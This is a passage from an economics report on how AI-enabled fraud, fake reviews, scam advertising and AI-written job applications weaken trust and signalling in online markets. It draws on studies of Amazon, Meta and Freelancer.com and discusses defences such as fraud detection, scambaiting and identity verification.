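In a healthy market, bad sellers should leave before good ones. In an early study of eBay, Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave. Sellers also received more negative feedback shortly before they left than they had on average over their time on the site. Some may have left because of the complaints. Others may have decided to leave and then stopped treating buyers well, in which case the negative feedback came too late to be an effective punishment.

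### Why a platform may put up with fraud

A platform benefits from keeping its buyers, but it often earns money from fraudulent sales too. Suppose the invented marketplace charges sellers 10%, so it takes $10 from a $100 fraud. If one victim in five would leave, and each would otherwise have made ten more $100 purchases, the fraud costs the platform an average of $20 in future fees, so it is better off stopping the fraud. If only one victim in 20 would leave, perhaps because the others blame the seller or have nowhere else to go, the platform loses an average of $5 in future fees and comes out $5 ahead by allowing the fraud, even though the victim still loses $100.

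A platform that sells advertising has a similar conflict. In a November 2025 investigation, which appears in Gulf Times as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, Reuters examined internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In one document, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud every day, and in another, that it earned about $7 billion a year from them.

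According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems rated fraud at least 95% certain. If they rated fraud likely but less certain than that, Meta charged the advertiser more. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. A document from November 2024 compared the likely cost of a settlement with the $3.5 billion that Meta took in every six months from the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk.

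Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also denied that the 0.15% was a hard limit or that Meta acts only when regulators force it to. He said the higher charges were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in Meta's tests they reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

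Even if the true share was well below 10%, the 95% rule shows how much the threshold for refusing a customer depends on who bears the loss. The online merchant in the earlier example did best to refuse any order with more than an 8% chance of fraud, because the merchant would lose the goods. A platform that sells a fraudster an advertisement loses nothing directly. If it has 100 advertisers who are each 90% likely to be fraudulent, a 95% rule lets about 90 fraudsters continue in order to spare about 10 honest businesses. A ban harms an honest business more than one refused order harms a shopper, so a platform has good reason to demand stronger evidence than a merchant does, but the gap between 8% and 95% is much harder to justify on those grounds alone.

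Charging suspected fraudsters more for advertisements should deter those who were barely making a profit. But those who take tens of thousands of dollars from each victim can easily afford the higher price, and the platform then earns more from each of their advertisements.

Several plaintiffs are trying to make Meta bear more of the cost. The Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026, Santa Clara County in California in May, and Rhode Island in October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. The federation also produced the $148 billion estimate of fraud losses, so it has a stake in how large they appear. Rhode Island wants Meta to pay penalties, refund consumers and give up its profits from scam advertisements. Meta has argued in court that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping every user from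 ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

### Fake reviews and the customers who believe them

Online shoppers judge strangers' goods mainly by their reviews, and sellers were faking reviews long before generative AI. Fake reviews are a useful test of the theory because researchers have been able to find out which products had them.

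*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) studied about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews in private Facebook groups. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) had already found sellers doing this for a wide array of products. Typically, a buyer orders the product, writes a five-star review and gets the price back through PayPal, sometimes with $5 or $10 on top. Research assistants watched the groups from October 2019 to June 2020 and recorded the products by hand. The researchers then followed these products and their closest competitors on Amazon, and paid shoppers to guess which ones had bought reviews.

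Amazon had all the conditions for a lemons market. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) estimate in a December 2024 draft that a genuine reviewer would be fully satisfied with an average product that had fake reviews 41% of the time, compared with 64% for other products. Fake reviews raised a product's rating by an average of 0.7 stars. Shoppers knew roughly how common fake reviews were but were poor at telling which products had them. Sellers who used fake reviews sold 27.2% more and raised their prices, while honest sellers sold 4.4% less and cut theirs, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*.

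To separate the effects of false information from those of distrust, the researchers simulated the market with and without each. The table shows the draft's results relative to a market with no fake reviews and complete trust.

| Simulated market | Units sold | Shoppers' welfare | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, trusting shoppers | +1.3% | −0.8% | +0.7% |
| No fake reviews, distrustful shoppers | −1.7% | +0.2% | −1.7% |
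| Fake reviews, distrustful shoppers | −0.3% | −0.7% | −1.0% |

Fake reviews persuade people to buy things they would otherwise not have bought, and distrust stops them from buying things they would have liked. These effects nearly cancel out in total units sold, so a platform's sales can look healthy while many buyers choose badly and others leave.

In the simulation, distrust on its own made shoppers very slightly better off, because sellers of good products could no longer rely on ratings to stand out and had to cut their prices. The price cuts moved money from sellers to shoppers, who gained about $240,000 after allowing for their worse choices. Sellers lost about $2 million in profit, and Amazon lost about $330,000 in revenue. The overall effect was a loss, which an analysis of shoppers alone would miss.

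In the same simulations, a platform gains more from shoppers' trust than from removing fake reviews, so it has a reason to do too little about them. Compared with the last row of the table, Amazon would lose about 0.8% of its revenue if it removed every fake review but shoppers stayed distrustful, and would gain about 1% if they regained their trust as well. It would gain the most, about 1.7%, if shoppers came to trust reviews while the fake ones remained, though Gandhi and colleagues doubt that this could last.

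These results come from a model, not from watching Amazon without fake reviews. The model lets prices and sales change but keeps the same products on the site, so it can't show honest sellers giving up. However, their profits fell by about 5% in the model, which could lead some to give up.

#### An experiment with 10,000 shoppers

Akesson and colleagues measured the effect of fake reviews directly. They asked a representative sample of 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to shop on a website that looked like Amazon. Each person chose among five headphones, dashboard cameras or cordless vacuum cleaners, all at the same price, and had a chance of receiving their pick. The consumer group Which? funded the study and had tested the products, rating one as a best buy and one as not worth buying. The researchers randomly chose who would see fake reviews of the worst product.

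Without fake reviews, about 11% of people chose the worst product. Inflated star ratings raised this by 5.8 percentage points, and adding glowing written reviews raised it by about 6 more, to roughly 22%. The researchers used a separate survey to measure what each product was worth to people who knew its quality. By that measure, fake ratings and reviews together cost shoppers about 12 cents for each dollar spent.

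That is at least 12 times the loss that Gandhi and colleagues estimated for Amazon in their draft, which was no more than about 1% of the price of a typical product. In the experiment, people had to choose one of five items, one of which had fake reviews, and prices could not change. On Amazon, shoppers can choose not to buy, most of the alternatives may be honest, and honest sellers cut their prices. The 12 cents is therefore better evidence of the loss to someone who encounters a fake than of the loss across a whole marketplace.

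Two of the experiment's findings are relevant to generative AI, although its fake reviews were adapted from real ones on Amazon, not written by AI. One group saw clumsy fakes, in which the reviewer might admit to being paid or describe the wrong product, and these worked about as well as polished ones. If bad fakes already deceive people, better writing may add little, and AI's main effect will be to produce more fake reviews at lower cost. The experiment also found that people who often shopped online were more likely to choose badly than people who rarely did, and they spent less time on the task.

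Distrust gave some protection. People who did not trust reviews lost about 8 cents per dollar, compared with 13 cents for those who did. A warning at the top of the page, with tips on how to spot fakes, cut the average loss by 44%. But warnings also do harm if they make people ignore honest reviews. In *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, Knapp reaches a similar conclusion from theory, finding that greater awareness of fakes has opposite effects on naive and aware shoppers.

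### Shops that cost almost nothing to open

A professional-looking online shop used to signal an honest seller, because a fraudster who expected to be shut down within days would not spend much on building one. Generative AI can now write the product descriptions, produce the pictures and answer customers. Suppose a convincing fake shop once cost $2,000 to set up, and that it takes $100 from each buyer and delivers nothing. The fraudster needed 20 victims to break even, so a platform could prevent a profit by closing the shop before its 21st sale. If AI cuts the setup cost to $100, the platform has to close it before the second sale.

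Reputation systems weaken for the same reason. A bad rating punishes a seller only if it is hard to start again under a new name. Rhode Island's complaint alleges that an advertiser banned by Meta can return as soon as it supplies a new email address or phone number. One advertisement in the suit, according to Stanciuc, claimed that a product could reverse Alzheimer's disease within 45 days, and Meta's public advertisement library held over 2,000 variants of it. The state also alleges that Meta's own AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers. No court has ruled on these claims. AI has made it easy to produce thousands of variants of an advertisement, but the number of variants does not prove that AI wrote them.

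An honest seller can lose customers to a copy of its own shop. A company that makes grooming tools for horses and pets has accused Meta of allowing advertisements for counterfeits that used pictures from the company's website, according to Law360's *Meta Ads Lifted Images For Knockoff Products, Suit Says*. Counterfeiters copied pictures before AI, but AI lets them alter the pictures enough to get past a search for exact copies and surround them with new text.

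As fake shops become easier to open, new honest shops find it harder to attract customers. An established seller has years of reviews and returning buyers, but a newcomer has only a website and some pictures, which are now cheap to fake. Fraud will therefore keep some honest sellers from ever opening, and a count of sellers that left the market won't include them.

### Why people leave

There is little public evidence that people have abandoned a large marketplace, dating service or social network because of AI-enabled deception. American online sales were still growing in late 2026. The surveys in Europe and Britain suggested that worried shoppers mostly moved to sellers they already knew. Meta's revenue was $90 billion in the first half of 2025, against roughly $160 billion in all of 2024, so scam advertising on the scale Reuters described had not driven away its other advertisers.

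People leave platforms for many reasons, so a fall in the number of users would not by itself show that they left because they lost trust. Someone may cancel a dating subscription after meeting a partner, or because the price went up. A social network can lose users to a rival with better videos, and a marketplace can lose sellers when it raises its fees. If a company asks departing users why they are going and lists "too many fake profiles" as a possible answer, some who choose it would have left anyway.

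A better method follows the eBay research and compares people who met a fraud with similar people who did not:

departures due to fraud = share of victims who leave − share of similar non-victims who leave

Suppose 45% of people who paid a fake seller buy nothing in the next six months, compared with 30% of people who bought the same kind of item from an honest seller. Fraud then accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points, or 1,500 departures among 10,000 victims. If half of those frauds would not have happened without AI, AI accounts for 750 of the departures.

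The comparison works only if the two groups are alike in other ways. People who pay fake sellers may be more attracted to bargains or newer to the site, and new users often leave quickly anyway. Comparing buyers who joined in the same month and searched for the same item would remove some of this difference. A platform that deletes fake shops in batches could do better by comparing people who tried to buy from them just before a deletion with people who tried just after, since which group someone falls into is more or less chance.

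Even a perfect comparison of this kind measures only how victims react, and misses everyone who leaves after hearing about fraud from a friend or the news. After the Madoff fraud, such people withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars. To measure this effect for AI-enabled fraud, a researcher would need to compare places or groups that heard about it at different times.

Platforms hold nearly all the data that such studies need and have little reason to publish results that might frighten customers. Gandhi and colleagues had to use research assistants in Facebook groups, and they inferred sales from changes in sellers' inventory because Amazon does not report sales figures.

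### How unravelling differs from ordinary decline

A market shrinks differently when it loses customers to fraud than when it loses them to a rival or a recession. The differences are in prices, who leaves and where the remaining sales go.

| What to measure | If fraud is unravelling the market | If the market is declining for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the same item from unknown and well-known sellers | Falls for unknown sellers only | Falls for both, or for neither |
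| Sellers who leave | Good unknown sellers go early | Weak sellers go first |
| Share of sales by well-known brands | Rises, most of all where quality is hard to judge | Changes little, or by a similar amount everywhere |

In a lemons market, an unknown seller has to offer a discount to compensate the buyer for the risk. Measuring that discount requires comparing what unknown and known sellers charge for the same item, because average prices can mislead. On Amazon, sellers who bought fake reviews raised their prices while honest sellers cut theirs, so the average could have moved either way. Some discount has always existed, so only a growing one suggests that trust is getting worse.

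Akerlof gives an example from India of how wide such a gap can become. Large city banks lent at 6% to 10%, while village moneylenders charged 15%, 25% or even 50%. Akerlof argues that outsiders who tried to profit by borrowing in the city and lending in the village would have attracted the people least likely to repay, because they didn't know the villagers as the moneylenders did. The rates alone don't prove this explanation, since a local moneylender with no competitors could also charge a great deal. But the example shows how a lack of trust can keep prices apart for a long time without closing the market.

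The departure of good sellers is the strongest sign of lost trust and the hardest to observe. Ratings are a poor measure of a seller's quality if competitors buy theirs. Rates of returns and repeat purchases are more reliable because they are harder to fake in large numbers. Cabral and Hortacsu found that eBay sellers with poor records left at a higher rate than those with good ones. That pattern has reversed if little-known sellers with few returns and many repeat customers start to leave at the higher rate. A researcher would also have to check where the good sellers went, since some may have moved to their own shops to avoid marketplace fees rather than stopped trading.

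Growing concentration on known brands is the easiest sign of lost trust to measure, but it is also the easiest to misread, because large companies gain customers through lower prices and faster delivery too. Akerlof observed that chain restaurants in America were most common along highways between cities, where few customers are local. Travellers can't judge an unfamiliar restaurant, so they choose a name they know, while locals can usually find somewhere they like better. If AI makes every online seller look equally convincing, more shoppers will have to choose the way travellers do, by picking a name they know.

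Comparing kinds of goods helps separate the effect of distrust from that of fast delivery. Fast delivery should help large sellers of both phone chargers and handmade furniture. Fear of fakes should help them more with furniture, which buyers have to judge from pictures and descriptions, than with a charger that has a standard model number and a manufacturer's seal. If large sellers' share of sales rose by 2 percentage points in goods that are easy to verify and 5 points in goods that are not, at most about 3 of the 5 points would be due to distrust. Some of those 3 points would have appeared without generative AI, so an analyst would also need to know whether the gap was already widening before 2022.

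Akerlof warned that the institutions that solve the problem of trust tend to be large, and that their power can do harm. If shoppers concentrate on one marketplace because they regard it as the only safe place to buy from strangers, it may protect them, but it can also charge sellers more because they have nowhere else to go. Higher fees mostly transfer money from sellers to the platform, but if they push up prices or drive out sellers with thin margins, they will also prevent some honest sales that fraud alone would not have stopped.

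## Job applications as a measured case

Buyers can no longer learn much from a professional-looking website, but online marketplaces publish too little data to show what that costs. Job applications are easier to study because the freelancing platform Freelancer.com gave researchers records of millions of applications from before and after generative AI, including the pay each applicant asked for, who got the job and how the employer rated the work.

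Most AI-written applications are lawful, and Freelancer.com offers workers a tool that writes them. The records therefore show what a market loses when a signal becomes easy to produce, even when no one commits fraud. An applicant who invents a degree or sends someone else to a video interview commits fraud. The wages and data that employers lose to such applicants are direct losses and need a separate estimate, as does the cost of checking applicants' identities.

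### Why a tailored application was a signal

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn from an effort that has no value in itself. Spence's main example was education. Even if a degree taught nothing useful, it would help employers recognise able workers as long as able people found it easier to earn. The signal works if

cost to an able worker < benefit of the signal < cost to a less able worker

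Suppose that tailoring an application to a job raises the chance of getting it by five percentage points, and that the job would leave the worker $100 better off. Tailoring is then worth $5. An able worker quickly understands what the job involves and writes the application in ten minutes, at a cost of $2. A less able worker would need 40 minutes, at a cost of $8, and so sends a standard letter instead. An employer who picks a tailored application therefore gets an able worker without testing anyone.

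If AI can tailor an application for 5 cents, both workers will do it. The employer then learns nothing from the tailoring. The able worker loses the advantage but saves nearly $2 of effort.

### What the platform's records show

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on an online platform between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. Each job had a budget of $30 to $250. Applicants sent a short proposal and a bid, the price they would charge for the whole job. Just over half of the jobs were posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The platform added its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and employers can't see who has used it.

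To measure tailoring, the researchers used a language model from Meta to answer nine questions about each proposal, with each answer scored 0, 1 or 2. Five questions covered tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and understood its goal. The other four covered general quality, such as relevant experience and clear English. Scores on the tailoring questions counted double, but were set to zero if the proposal was nearly identical to another from the same worker. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

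The researchers chose not to train their measure on which proposals had won jobs. Employers' reasons for choosing a proposal could change once AI arrived, which would also change what such a measure meant.

Every applicant also named a price, so the researchers could put a dollar value on the signal by comparing how employers responded to better proposals and to lower bids. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 cut in the bid. From late March 2024, the same difference in score was worth a $15 cut. By this estimate the signal kept more than half its value, though Galdin and Silbert describe it as having collapsed.

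The signal weakened because employers could no longer tell from a proposal's text how much effort the worker had put in. One measure of that effort is the time between opening a job posting and applying for it. Before ChatGPT, workers took about a minute and a half on average, and the same worker scored higher on proposals that took longer. Hired workers who had spent more time on their proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, time spent still predicted five-star work, but the proposal's score did not. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

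*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a second study of the same platform, supports this result with a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in wording between a proposal and the job description. It uses eight months of data on about 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. After the platform launched its tool, the link between tailoring and getting a callback weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and getting an offer weakened by 79%. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool may not account for all of the change.

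Applicants used the tool for only 17% of their letters. Employers couldn't tell which ones, so they gave less weight to tailoring in all of them, including those that applicants had written themselves. This is an externality like the one fake listings impose on honest sellers. Employers also relied slightly more on workers' past reviews when deciding whom to contact, which favours established workers over newcomers without reviews.

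### Inferring ability from bids and minutes

Besides changing proposals, AI changed how quickly people could write code during this period, and probably which jobs employers posted. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost, the lowest pay they would accept for the job. The records contain neither, so the researchers inferred both from workers' choices.

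A higher bid brings in more money if it wins but is less likely to win. For a worker who has chosen the best possible bid:

bid − cost = chance of being hired ÷ fall in that chance for each extra dollar

If a bid has a 5% chance of winning and each extra dollar lowers that chance by 0.05 percentage points, the margin is $100, so a bid of $150 implies a cost of $50. The study's estimates are close to this, with an average bid of $149 and an average cost of $46.

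They inferred ability in a similar way. A worker keeps improving a proposal until the expected gain from another minute no longer justifies the effort. If two workers face the same odds and the same margin, but one works for one minute and the other for three, the second must find the effort easier. They interpreted this as higher ability. It could also mean that the second worker was keener or less busy, although the link between effort and five-star ratings suggests that ability explains at least part of the difference.

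By these estimates, employers would pay $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. Workers' reputation, country and how quickly they found the job explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The correlation between ability and the proposal's score was 0.55. Reviews still mattered to employers, but they revealed little about this kind of ability.

### Why sorting suffers more than surplus

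The researchers then simulated the same market without proposals, so employers could choose only by price and by what they could see of a worker's record and background.

| Outcome | Change when signals disappear |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
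| Employers' surplus | Up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Employers choose workers much less well without signals, but the market as a whole loses little. One reason is that the 19% fall in hiring applies only to the ablest fifth of workers. If they had won 30 of every 100 jobs before, they would now win about 24. Other workers would do those six jobs less well, but most of the gain from having the work done would remain.

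Lower pay also makes up for much of what employers lose. Winning bids fall from $108 to $103 on average because workers who can't show their ability have to compete on price. That $5 is a transfer from workers to employers, so it doesn't add to the total loss.

Less able workers also tend to accept lower pay, perhaps because they have fewer other offers. The estimates imply that an applicant whose work is worth $40 more to an employer typically needs about $11 more to take the job, so hiring the less able applicant instead reduces surplus by about $29 rather than $40.

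Finally, applicants no longer spend time on proposals. They used to spend about a minute and a half on each one, and the average job attracted 29, so each job took up more than 40 minutes of applicants' time. Only one applicant could win the job, and the only use of all that work was to help the employer choose.

In the model, total surplus is roughly $130 per job, so the 1% loss is little more than a dollar. Even if employers knew every applicant's ability exactly, total surplus would be only a few per cent higher. Information about ability was never worth much to this market as a whole, but it was worth a lot to able workers. Workers who were both able and expensive suffered most, with employers hiring them 24% less often.

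### Experiments in which researchers knew who was an expert

Galdin and Silbert had to infer ability, but *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports an experiment in which the writers' expertise was known to the researchers. They asked 343 people to write pitches for jobs or start-up funding. Each person wrote about one field they had experience in and one they did not, first alone and then with ChatGPT. About 800 people with hiring or investing experience read the pitches, knowing which ones had involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that each writer was an expert.

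ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. Readers rated the AI-assisted pitches higher, but on average they didn't think the writers were more likely to be experts, and they became less sure of their judgments. They were confident and right about 22% of the time without ChatGPT and 19% with it. They were also confident and wrong slightly less often with it. The simplest measure of error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, rose too little to rule out chance.

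The readers also said they would pay 6% to 9% more for better evidence, such as a background check or market research. That was an extra $2.10 to $2.40 per pitch, on top of about $37. Because these are stated amounts rather than actual purchases, analysts should be careful about multiplying them. For example, the average coding job on Freelancer.com attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release. Better evidence on all of them would cost $132 to $151, more than the typical winning bid, so it wouldn't make sense for an employer to buy it for every applicant.

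AI can also make screening more accurate if it helps experts more than novices. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 7 out of 10 and a novice's 4. If AI adds one point for the expert and three for the novice, the gap shrinks from three points to one, and the reader can hardly tell them apart. If it adds three for the expert and one for the novice, the gap grows to five. Cowgill and colleagues found some evidence of the second pattern among writers from countries where English is not the main language. The experts in this group knew the vocabulary of their field and seemed to get more out of ChatGPT than the novices did. Screening errors for these writers fell by about 16% on one measure, but readers' uncertainty hardly changed, so the benefit is less certain than the harm found elsewhere.

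In *Labor Market Signals*, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted cover letters win interviews. They had 137 students at two Dutch universities write letters to one of four large companies, some with ChatGPT and some without. Company recruiters, who did not know about the two groups, gave slightly higher grades to letters from students with ChatGPT, and weak writers gained the most. But ChatGPT mainly improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. Students with ChatGPT were no more likely to get an interview, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

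In a follow-up with 401 other recruiters, those who tried to identify the AI-assisted letters were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. When told which letters involved AI, recruiters did not mark those letters down, but they rated the best unaided letters more highly. Good writers who work unaided therefore miss out on higher ratings when employers can't tell who had help. The students used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so AI may now improve the personal parts of a letter too.

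The researchers also modelled a market in which the best firms compete for the best graduates and estimated that AI-assisted letters would reduce its efficiency by up to 0.8%. That is close to Galdin and Silbert's 1%, although both figures depend on their models' assumptions.

### How far the results carry

The simulation removes the signal entirely, but the real signal still had more than half of its value in 2024. The simulated losses are therefore probably too high for that year, though AI has improved since then and the signal may have weakened further. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed after the platform launched its tool. This is consistent with the simulation, in which the share of jobs filled barely falls, but we can't tell from it whether total surplus fell by 1% or some other small amount.

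The simulation understates the loss in other ways too. It keeps the same workers in the market, so able workers can't leave as the sellers of good cars do in Akerlof's model. It also ignores the time employers spend reading. After ChatGPT's release, employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12. If each of the extra five takes a minute to read, at $24 an hour, the cost is about $2 per job, which is more than the loss from worse hiring. AI may not have caused the whole increase, but checking can easily cost more than the mistakes it is meant to prevent.

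The results may not apply to permanent jobs. Freelancers compete on price, so employers who can no longer recognise ability at least pay less. An employer with a fixed salary scale doesn't get that saving. A bad choice on Freelancer.com also spoils a job worth about $100, while a bad permanent hire can cost a firm far more. But firms usually interview candidates for permanent jobs, and many check references, so they depend less on the application.

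The 1% is an even poorer guide to markets with fraud, where losing the same amount of information could do much more damage. An employer on Freelancer.com who chooses badly usually still gets the job done, though by a less able worker. But a shopper who chooses a fake shop receives nothing, and the entire surplus from an honest sale is lost.

### What employers can use instead

In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests that employers could replace the written application with live interviews, live tests or trial contracts in which a worker does the first 10% of a job before the employer commits to the rest. On a $108 job, a failed trial would cost about $11.

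Interviews are expensive because they take up employees' time, and AI may reduce that cost. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each of 70,000 applicants. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days. The last two figures rose by almost the same proportion, so the additional recruits seem to have stayed through the first month about as often as the others, with no obvious fall in quality. The experiment compared two kinds of interviewer, so it doesn't show how well an interview replaces a written application.

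Using AI to read applications could create a different problem, as employers may end up selecting applicants partly for their choice of software. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference has nothing to do with the candidate's quality. Similarly, when Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade their students' letters, it gave higher marks to those it had helped to write.

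Better rules for screening applicants can recover only part of the lost information. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) analyses an employer who can set any requirements for cover letters and take-home assignments. Some applicants produce strong material because they are good at the job and others because they are good at using AI, and the employer can't observe either skill directly. This limits every screening rule, including those that leave some decisions to chance.

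Cover letters also used to show that an applicant wanted a particular job, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*. Employers may find that signal easier to replace. For example, if a platform let each worker mark only five applications a month as favourites, interest would again be hard to fake, however good the writing tools became.

### Using the method in another market

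Researchers could study other written signals in the same way, including builders' quotes, tenants' letters to landlords and applications for grants. They would need texts from before and after AI, prices or some other measure of what people gave up to get a better signal, and a record of how things turned out. The cost of losing the signal is then:

loss = (choices that change × surplus lost on each) + extra checking − effort saved on signalling

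Suppose homeowners in a city hire builders for 10,000 jobs a year and get four written quotes for each. Before AI, a detailed quote improved a builder's chances as much as a $200 price cut, because careful builders found it easier to write one. After AI, it improves them only as much as a $120 cut. The $80 difference measures how much less homeowners trust a detailed quote. It doesn't measure how many of them now choose a worse builder or what that costs, so multiplying it by 10,000 jobs to get $800,000 would not give the total loss.

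Suppose instead that 600 jobs go to a worse builder. Homeowners also spend 15 minutes per job checking references, at $24 an hour, and builders save 20 minutes on each quote, at $30 an hour. The table shows the result for two kinds of work.

| | Painting | Structural repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus lost when a worse builder gets the job | $150 | $1,500 |
| Loss on 600 jobs | $90,000 | $900,000 |
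| Extra checking | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Builders' time saved | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Net result | Gain of $250,000 | Loss of $560,000 |

The city is better off without the signal for painting jobs, because builders were spending more on writing quotes than the information was worth, but losing it does serious harm for structural repairs.

The 600 is the hardest number to find. Most jobs of this kind on Freelancer.com take hours or days, and employers can rate the work as soon as it is finished, but a homeowner may not discover bad structural work for years. A researcher could compare later repair claims from homeowners who had only quotes to go by with claims from those who had hired the builder before. If claims rose only among first-time customers after AI arrived, the weaker signal would be a likely cause.

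## Estimating what defences and trusted institutions win back

Employers who learn nothing from a written application can hold interviews instead, and other markets adapt too. Marketplaces improve their checks, banks hold suspicious payments for longer, and buyers find out which suppliers they can rely on. An estimate that holds defences fixed while AI improves therefore overstates the long-run cost of fraud. But adaptation also costs money and inconveniences honest people, so an analyst has to make two corrections:

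long-run cost = cost with old defences − losses that new defences prevent + cost of new defences

The last term includes false alarms and any fraud that the new defences push elsewhere.

Suppose the invented marketplace spends $3 million a year on a defence that halves the fraudulent share, the lost sales and the time each buyer spends checking.

| Annual cost of AI-enabled fraud | Old defences | New defence |
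|---|---|---|
| Sales that fear prevents | $5.5 million | $2.75 million |
| Buyers' checks | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| The defence itself | | $3.0 million |
| Indirect and defence costs | $13.1 million | About $9.7 million |
| Surplus that fraudulent sales displace | $4.0 million | $1.0 million |
| All value destroyed | $17.1 million | About $10.7 million |

The cost of checking falls by slightly less than half because the 250,000 buyers who return also check sellers. The displaced surplus falls by three-quarters. Fraudulent sales drop from 300,000 to 150,000, which is only 50,000 more than without AI.

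An estimate of the indirect and defence costs would be more than a third too high if it held defences fixed, and almost a third too low if it treated the new defence as free. The $3 million also has to cover the harm to honest sellers whom the defence blocks by mistake. At the earlier average loss of $11 per missing purchase, wrongly blocking just over 3% of honest sales would cancel the saving in indirect and defence costs.

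Defences also take time to build. If this one starts working, and costing money, only after two years, the total cost over five years is about $55 million, compared with $66 million if the old defences stay in place throughout and $48 million if the new one works from the start.

### Detecting fraud with AI

Banks can use AI to compare a payment with the customer's habits and the recipient's history, without judging whether a voice or face is real. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes how British payment firms have strengthened such checks since 2023. Some that used to intervene whenever a payment exceeded a fixed sum now also consider the customer's risk and the likely type of scam. One firm introduced machine-learning models, delays on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about 50% below its own forecast, but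 it made several changes at once, so the figure doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

Because fraud is rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags honest payments, so the estimate should include the cost of those false alarms. Still, stopping a payment is much easier than getting the money back. Under Britain's refund rules, the firms that sent the payments recovered only 16% of the money in eligible claims.

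Defenders can also make fraud less profitable by wasting fraudsters' time. In *scambaiting*, a chatbot poses as a victim and tries to learn which bank accounts the criminals use, so that banks can close them. Suppose an attempt costs a fraudster $1.05, including bank accounts, and has a 2% chance of bringing in $70, for an average profit of 35 cents. If a quarter of the apparent victims are chatbots, average takings fall from $1.40 to $1.05 and the profit disappears, even before any bank closes an account.

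*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models this contest with AI on both sides. Scammers who screen targets carefully lose some real victims, but those who screen too little reveal accounts to chatbots posing as victims. In the simulations, scamming became unprofitable once chatbots were common enough, and defenders came out ahead when both sides improved at the same pace. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet shown that they hold against real criminals.

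### Proving where something came from

Unlike a detector, which looks for signs of fraud, proof of origin lets honest people show that they are genuine. A newspaper can attach a digital signature to a photograph, using a key that only the newspaper holds. Anyone with the right software can confirm that the newspaper issued the picture and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't prove that the caption is true or that nobody staged the scene.

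British banks offer an identity check called Confirmation of Payee, which shows customers whether the name they entered matches the account they are about to pay. The largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, covering about 90% of transactions on the country's two main systems for bank transfers. It can expose a criminal who claims to be a known supplier, but it won't help a customer who has agreed to pay a stranger who gives their real name.

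The value of such proof depends on how many honest people have it. Suppose the invented marketplace offers sellers a verified identity that fraudsters can't obtain, and 3% of sales are fraudulent. If verified sellers make 20% of honest sales, about 4% of the remaining sales are fraudulent, so a buyer learns very little from a seller's lack of verification. If they make 90% of honest sales, about 24% of the remaining sales are fraudulent. That is above the 17.9% at which trade stops, so unverified sellers can't sell anything, even though about three-quarters of their sales would be honest. An analyst should subtract the checking time that verification saves and add the sales that these honest sellers lose.

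Payment firms told Frontier Economics about a similar problem. They said that sharing fraud data is worthwhile only when most firms take part, and that small firms may face high costs for little benefit.

### Guarantees and refunds

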